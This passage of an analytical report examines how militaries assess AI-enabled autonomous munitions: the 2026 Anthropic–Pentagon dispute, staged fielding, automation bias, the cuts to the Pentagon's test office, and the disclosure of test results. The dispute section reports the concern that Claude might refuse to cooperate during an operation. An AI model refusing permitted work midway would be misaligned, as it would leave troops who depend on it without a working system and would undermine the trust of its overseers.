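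Amodei gave no error rate and did not say how reliable a system would have to be, so outsiders cannot check his judgment from the statement. He was also writing about large general-purpose models, so a small recogniser trained for one task needs its own evidence, which could be more or less favourable.

The Department's replies mostly concerned who should decide. On the same day, its spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote that it did not want to use AI "to develop autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement", AP reported. He wanted the Department to be able to use Claude "for all lawful purposes". On 27 February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, demanded "full, unrestricted access to Anthropic's models for every LAWFUL purpose" and ordered the Department to designate the company a supply chain risk. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross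 Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) reproduces the post in which he made the demand. The same court's earlier *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* summarises the Department's position as being that it, not a private company, must decide what its AI tools can safely do.

The Department doesn't appear to have claimed publicly that current models are reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said on a podcast in March that he needed "a reliable, steady partner", according to *Pentagon Tech Chief Emil Michael Slams Anthropic* (Gairola, 2026), but he was talking about the supplier. He came closest to addressing Amodei's point when he said that the military was developing procedures for different levels of autonomy depending on the risk, as SecurityWeek's *Pentagon's Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company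 Anthropic* reports.

In a memorandum of 2 March, Michael also wrote that Claude could "degrade as new data is introduced" and that the Department would be operating a "black box controlled by a hostile party". The government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that a deployed model stays fixed and that the company cannot access or alter it. Cloud providers and the Department test each new model before it enters use.

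In August the district court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. In September a federal appeals court upheld a separate designation by two votes to one. The judges thought it reasonable to fear that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation, according to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that they also found it sufficient that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates. Anthropic asked for a rehearing, according to UA.News' *Anthropic asks US appeals court to reconsider case over Pentagon decision*. On 20 November Michael still called the company a supply chain risk in an interview quoted in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

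Evidence that deployed models stay fixed addresses Michael's worry about degradation in the model itself, but an agent built on a fixed model can still change through its memory and tools. It is also reasonable to test for the refusals that concern him, because a system that stops working during an operation can endanger the troops who depend on it.

The dispute also shows that a contract can make evidence out of date. In March the Department's chief information officer gave its units 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. If a unit replaces Claude with another company's model inside an agent, it has a new system, and this should count as a material change even if the screens and instructions look the same.

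### How to keep an assessment current

To manage the uncertainty that testers can't remove, Richard and colleagues propose setting conditions under which evidence expires and making someone responsible for what remains unknown. They treat the decision to field a system as continuing for as long as the system is in use. For the munition, such a scheme could have five parts.

**Staged fielding.** The force tests a new version on unarmed flights and on flights where the crew approves every strike, then gives it to a few units before the rest. If an update introduces a fault that causes a false alarm on 1% of flights, there is an 18% chance of seeing at least one false alarm in the first 20 flights and an 87% chance in the first 200. A force that pauses at both points will probably discover the fault before it has thousands of the munitions in use. Each stage needs a written condition for moving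 to the next, and a material change sends the munition back to an earlier stage.

Crews report wrongful attacks and near misses and record the software version and conditions for each. They also log uneventful flights so that assessors can calculate the incident rate.

The evidence behind an assessment expires on a set date, after a set number of flights, or after an event such as the discovery of a new decoy, whichever comes first. Evidence about target recognition might last six months, and evidence about decoys two weeks. Once evidence expires, the crew must approve every strike until testers renew it.

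The force sets the triggers for withdrawing a munition before anyone has a reason to argue about them. If the claimed false-alarm rate is 0.1%, about one false alarm is expected in 1,000 flights. A rule that grounds the munition after four false alarms in that many flights would wrongly ground one that meets the claimed rate about 2% of the time, and would catch one whose true rate is 0.5% almost three-quarters of the time. Grounding it after three would raise these figures to about 8% and 88%. A single attack outside the permitted area should ground the munition, because the monitor was supposed to prevent it.

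One named officer owns and signs a list of what nobody has tested, and can ground the munition without the programme office's consent. If a committee owns the list, each member can assume that somebody else is watching it.

### Evidence that only use can supply

This scheme's central weakness is that some of the evidence can come only from using the weapon. Testers can imitate an enemy's countermeasures, but they learn the real ones in combat. If a command system makes an error in service, the result may be a poor plan that an officer rejects, whereas a munition that needs no approval may kill a farmer before anyone knows it has made an error.

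This evidence also arrives late. Suppose the force learns of only one wrongful attack in five, because most happen behind enemy lines. A rule that suspends use of the munition after four reports would then take effect only after an average of 20 wrongful attacks. The munition's record would also look best where the force could observe least, because a smaller share of wrongful attacks would be reported there.

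The law also requires users to be able to anticipate the effects of an attack before they launch it, so they cannot launch the munition over a village to find out what it does there. Evidence from use can confirm or correct a forecast, but the force needs a sound forecast first. Unlike patients in a drug trial, the people under the munition have not agreed to be test subjects.

The stages in which the crew still approves every strike reduce the problem, and so does starting where an error would do little harm. Before each new stage, assessors should ask whether the harm would be tolerable if the claim they hope to confirm were false. It might be tolerable with 20 munitions over an empty desert, but it would not be with a swarm over a city. A force that could gather the missing evidence only by fighting in a city should therefore not field the swarm there.

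## Can the people and institutions that assess weapons be relied on?

If a force fields the munition in stages, the crews who approve its first strikes have to catch its mistakes, testers have to report them, and officials have to act on the reports. None of this is certain to happen. People often accept a machine's wrong answer, and some of the officials who judge a weapon also want to buy it.

### Why people accept a machine's wrong answer

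Automation bias can lead an operator to act on bad advice, for instance by approving an attack on a tractor because the display shows "tank". It can also make an operator overlook a danger because the machine gave no warning.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments on how people respond to a robot's bad advice. Participants flew a simulated drone mission over 12 sites. At each site they saw eight aerial pictures for 0.65 seconds each, half marked with a symbol for enemies and half with one for civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants said which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed, and they answered again before choosing whether to fire a missile. They knew that the robot could make mistakes, but not that its answers were random.

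| | Laboratory | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 students | 423 people in the US |
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers changed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final answers that were correct when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

When a random adviser disagrees with someone who is right 65% of the time, the adviser is right only 35% of the time. The online participants still switched to the adviser's answer in two-thirds of these cases, and ended up less accurate than if they had tossed a coin. A robot with a face and gestures changed people's answers only slightly more often than a machine that showed its answer as text (68% against 65%), so a plainer display would probably not solve the problem.

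Participants who changed their first answers had been about 50% confident in them, compared with about 66% for those who did not. A munition's crew would be least confident when smoke or darkness obscures the image, which is also when the recogniser is likely to perform poorly. More reassuringly, participants were less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse.

Holbrook and colleagues stress that their task did not resemble real military targeting. The participants had no relevant training, were under little stress and never learned whether they had been right. The researchers had also adjusted the task to make participants unsure. The 58% and 67% figures are therefore unsuitable for an assessment of a trained crew. The experiments had no human adviser for comparison, so they do not show that people defer to machines more than to colleagues.

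In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a person or from AI. People who knew least about AI slightly distrusted it, those who knew a little trusted it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. If the same holds for soldiers, a short introductory course could make them worse at catching errors. Lancaster University's *Why relying on AI may lead to poor decision making* describes another civilian experiment, in which people judged whether faces were real or synthetic. It reports that AI may more easily mislead participants who view it positively.

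### Operators who cannot foresee the weapon's behaviour

Suppose the munition begins a wrongful attack on 1% of flights, and the assessors assume that operators will stop 90% of these attacks. They would report a wrongful attack rate of 0.1%. But if operators would recognise 90% when judging alone, then defer to the display in 60% of those cases, they would stop only 36% of the attacks, and the real rate would be 0.64%.

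To recognise a mistake, an operator needs some idea of what the munition should be doing. An operator who knows that the recogniser confuses long pipes with gun barrels can look for a pipe. If operators know only that it is usually right, they cannot tell from the munition's turn towards a vehicle and the label "tank" whether the vehicle is a tank or a tractor.

A nervous operator might stop half of all attacks without being able to tell lawful ones from wrongful ones. Wrongful attacks would fall by half, but so would the number of tanks destroyed, and the force could have achieved the same result by launching half as many munitions. An assessment that relies on operators to intervene therefore needs evidence that they stop a larger share of wrongful attacks than of lawful ones.

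### What training and interfaces can improve

Letting people experience a machine's failures in training seems to reduce the risk that they will rely on it too much. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, had 24 people run a simulated process-control system with software that diagnosed faults. Those who had met wrong diagnoses in training checked later ones more thoroughly, although this did not remove the risk completely.

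Interfaces can also make people think before they accept advice, for example by showing the advice only on request. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) found that such designs reduced over-reliance on AI in a task about healthier meals, compared with adding explanations to the advice. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best, so an army that chooses displays by crew preference may choose less effective ones.

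Holbrook and colleagues suggest trying similar designs for decisions about killing, but have not tested them. Their results are a reason for caution, because participants committed to an answer before the robot gave its view and still changed it in most cases of disagreement.

A force could test how reliably its crews stop wrongful attacks by planting errors in drills. If crews stop 54 of 60 planted wrongful attacks, their true success rate in such drills is probably between about 80% and 95%. But if one attack in ten is wrong in the drill and one in 1,000 in service, the drill will overstate their performance in service, because people are worse at spotting things they rarely see. Drills with errors that rare would have to be much longer to include enough of them, and crews who expect planted errors may also stop attacks that should go ahead.

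### Assessors who depend on the maker

Assessors have their own reasons to accept a wrong answer, and much of their evidence comes from the company that wants to sell the weapon. Suppose the maker flies the munition 100 times over each of 12 villages. It raises one false alarm over each of ten villages and ten over each of the other two, for an overall rate of 2.5%. If the maller leaves out those two villages because it suspects a camera fault, the rate falls to 1%. The maker may honestly believe the camera was faulty, but assessors who receive only the results from the other ten villages cannot question that explanation.

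Secrecy reduces the number of people who might notice gaps in the data. A university statistician could probably identify the villages missing from it in an afternoon, but has no clearance to see it. People with clearance often work for the force or its suppliers, and may hope to continue doing so.

Schedules also push testers toward approval. Testers get blamed immediately for holding up a good weapon, but may not be blamed for passing a bad one until years later, if ever, especially if the victims are behind enemy lines. Delay can also do real harm, because soldiers who wait another year for the munition must fight with something else and may die as a result.

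Bad news can also fail to reach a minister without anyone lying. If a doubtful result has to pass through four levels of management, and each has an 80% chance of passing it on, the minister will hear of it only 41% of the time. The US Army's incomplete request to release new Patriot software may be an example.

### The cuts to the Pentagon's test office

Congress tried to deal with these pressures in 1983 by creating an office under a Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who reports to both the defence secretary and Congress. The services still run most of their own tests, but the office oversees those tests and gives a second opinion. It also issued the 2024 manual on testing AI.

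On 27 May 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. According to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025), he blamed "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" in his memo for slowing the delivery of weapons. He expected to save $300 million a year. He also ended the office's contractor support, which Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* (2025) put at 100 to 200 people.

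Accounts of the office's earlier size differ. The table in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO, adds up to 89 authorised civilian posts in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 by January 2026. A letter to Hegseth from two Democratic critics, published by Senator Warren's office (2026), gives a starting figure of 126 posts and cites the same report's slides. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) says 106 of those 126 posts were filled.

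The number of weapon programmes that the office oversees fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. It had been between 237 and 266 for the previous four years. Some programmes had finished testing, merged or been cancelled, and the office decided that it no longer needed to watch others. Even with the shorter list, the office had almost four programmes for each civilian post in January 2026, compared with two or three before the cuts.

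GAO found that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. Staff told the auditors they had more programmes to cover, some in fields they did not know. Staff also lost access to test data for about two months when the contractor stopped work. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports gaps in expertise on electronic warfare, which includes the jamming that could block the munition's stop command. The reorganisation also abolished the directorate for emerging technologies, though the office has since built up new units for cyber and space.

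Fast-track programmes worry the staff most. In February 2026 the office oversaw only 15 of about 110 such programmes, and staff feared that the services could use this route to avoid testing that the law would otherwise require. An army that needed the munition quickly might well buy it this way.

Hegseth defended the faster approach in November 2025, saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* (Defense One, 2025) reports that some former officials were less alarmed than the critics and said the cut might weaken the office's second opinions without affecting safety. According to Military Times, the auditors identified a risk but no confirmed case of a weapon reaching troops with an undetected fault. That is only mildly reassuring, because an office with fewer staff is less likely to detect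 such a fault.

Congress has since required the Department to request enough money for the office to do its legal duties. It also asked for a report on the effects of the cuts, but had not received it by May 2026. Senator Jack Reed, who called the reorganisation "reckless and damaging", is in line to chair the Senate Armed Services Committee from January 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). He could press for more staff, but rebuilding lost expertise would take longer than restoring posts.

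### How accurate have other impact assessments been?

Even well-staffed assessors may forecast badly. Environmental assessors have had decades of practice, but *Dealing with uncertainty in impact assessment*, from the Australian and New Zealand professional body EIANZ, mentions only a handful of studies that tried to check assessors' predictions.

The first national audit, in Australia, covered important predictions that were precise enough to test. On average they were 44% accurate, with 53% accuracy where the impact was no worse than expected and 33% where it was worse. If accuracy here means the smaller of the predicted and actual figures divided by the larger, 33% would mean that the actual harm was about three times what the assessors forecast.

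Wood, Dipper and Jones (2000) got a more favourable result from 28 British projects. They examined 865 predictions and could check 488, of which they judged 79% accurate or nearly so. The Australian figure measures how close the numbers were rather than how many predictions passed, so both results can be true. They could not check the other 377 predictions, and depending on how those turned out, the share of all 865 that were accurate or nearly so could be anywhere from 44% to 88%.

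Some things are much easier to forecast than others. At Olympic Dam, an Australian mine, *A retrospective view of the quality of the fauna component* compared the original assessment with ten years of monitoring. The assessment had confirmed or predicted over 95% of the amphibian, reptile and bird species later recorded there, but did less well on mammals. These results show how well it listed the species in the area, not how well it forecast the mine's effects on them, and an assessment can miss fewer species simply by listing more. The review of existing literature was useful, but the brief pilot survey of animals was of little value, so assessors of the munition should perhaps be equally wary of a one-week traffic count.

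These audits cannot give an error rate for predictions about weapons, which face an enemy and are harder to inspect afterwards. A forecast can also look wrong because people acted on it and prevented the harm, as when assessors predict that the munition will hit tractors and the force keeps it away from farms. But the audits do show that experienced people with good access to a site can be wrong by a wide margin, and that many official predictions are impossible to check. For example, "civilian harm will be minimal" is too vague to test, and a testable version would give a figure, such as "fewer than one civilian vehicle hit in 1,000 flights".

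*Environmental auditing*, a study of artificial waterways in Western Australia, separates three things an audit can examine: whether the developer obeyed the conditions of approval, whether the predictions were right, and whether the assessment procedure worked. The distinction would be useful for weapons because if a munition hits a bus after its crew ignored the permitted area, the forecast for that area may still have been sound.

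### Canada's questionnaire

Canada's algorithmic impact assessment is closer in subject because it deals with software, but its record provides less evidence about accuracy. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* describes four impact levels, each with its own required safeguards. Departments must publish their assessments and update them on a schedule and whenever the system's functions change. Adopting the safeguards does not lower a project's level. Under the same rule, a programme office could not rate the munition as low-risk merely because the office had promised to train the crews.

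Compliance was poor at first. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* relayed a newspaper report that only one assessment had been submitted, by the Treasury Board, which runs the scheme. The defence department had failed to do one. An official quoted in World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* said that the quality of assessments has since improved but still varies. He thought they were more robust when agencies worked with his team, which is optional.

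Government of Canada (2025) guidance also describes peer review, in which outside experts check the assessment and its supporting documents for technical soundness. Peer review can catch careless answers, but it cannot show whether a system rated as low-impact later did little harm. Nobody appears to have published an audit comparing Canada's scores with what happened to the people affected. Until someone does, the scheme is useful evidence that governments can make departments complete and publish assessments, but not that those assessments reliably predict harm.

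### Remedies and what they cost

An independent tester needs a separate budget, secure employment and the right to collect its own data as well as receive data from others. Otherwise a second team may leave out the two bad villages, as the maker did. The $300 million that Hegseth hoped to save is 0.02% of the $1.5 trillion that the Pentagon proposed to spend in 2027, so delay is a more serious drawback of testing than expense. Bringing testers in earlier would reduce the delay. GAO recommended this and 12 other changes in December 2025, and the Department fully accepted seven of the 13. By August 2026 it had not acted on any, according to Senator Warren's office.

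The test office's deputy directors also lost standing in the reorganisation, having previously ranked roughly with a two-star general. A more junior official who thinks a weapon that a general favours is unsafe will find it harder to get a hearing.

Hostile test teams, or red teams, are a good way to find faults that the maker has no wish to find. Using two teams that don't communicate also gives a rough estimate of what both have missed. If the first finds $a$ faults, the second finds $b$, and $c$ are on both lists, the estimated total is

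$$N = \frac{a\,b}{c}$$

If one team finds 12 faults, the other finds ten, and six are on both lists, the estimated total number of faults is 20. The teams have found 16 different faults between them, so about four remain. The true total is probably higher, because the formula assumes that all faults are equally easy to find, and some will be hard for both teams. The second team costs as much as the first and will mostly rediscover known faults, so the expense is hard to justify to a finance ministry.

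An incident database lets one unit learn from another's near misses. American aviation has had a confidential one since 1976. NASA runs it and removes names, and people who report their own mistakes get some protection from penalties. An army could copy this, but it would have to accept that some crews would escape punishment for carelessness. Allies could share stripped-down entries such as "attacked a vehicle carrying a long load, in daylight, with a working link". These would not reveal which munition was involved, but they would also omit details an engineer needs.

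States can compare their review methods without revealing any results. In 2018 Australia gave the Geneva expert group a paper describing how it reviews new weapons. Such descriptions have limited value, because two states can follow the same steps and reach opposite verdicts. Reviewers in several countries could learn more by assessing the same file on an invented munition. If three approved it and two refused, they could find out which piece of evidence they disagreed about. The exercise would take a few weeks of lawyers' and engineers' time and would help prepare for shared validation standards, although a state might review the invented weapon more carefully than its own.

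### Would disclosure help the enemy?

Publishing more about tests could also show an enemy how to defeat a weapon. If a report shows that the munition fails to recognise tanks under metal roofs, the enemy will hide its tanks under them. The problem is worse for weapons that share a recogniser.

On 30 July 2026, the Pentagon withdrew 25 years of its test office's unclassified annual reports from public view. According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026), it argued that adversaries could use AI to combine scattered facts into detailed profiles of American vulnerabilities. Readers now need an official access card, which requires a background check.

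Critics reply that the law requires the reports to be public. POGO (2026), a watchdog group, cites one statute that requires an unclassified annual report and another that requires the Pentagon to put reports to Congress online. It also found that the files were still on the Pentagon's website on 17 August and only the links were missing. It has republished the files. In Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026), a budget campaigner says Congress would have much less information for deciding what to buy.

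The Pentagon's argument is somewhat persuasive for new reports, since software can now search thousands of documents and combine facts that are harmless separately. It is much weaker for old reports, which any interested government has had years to copy. Secrecy also harms the military itself if test findings don't reach its crews, as happened with Patriot. An enemy can discover some weaknesses by watching the munition or testing captured ones, but the legislators who fund it can't.

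A force could reasonably keep particular failures secret while publishing how many test flights it made, who ran them, what limit it set beforehand and whether the munition met it. It would have to describe the test conditions broadly, because a full list would also reveal to an enemy which conditions, such as snow, had not been tested. Legislators and inspectors with clearance could see the rest. The public would have to trust these legislators and inspectors, who would need their own technical staff to understand the material.

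The force could also publish a cryptographic hash of the full report, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one character of the text. The code would reveal nothing about the munition, but after an accident an inquiry could use it to check that the report it received was the one officials had signed.
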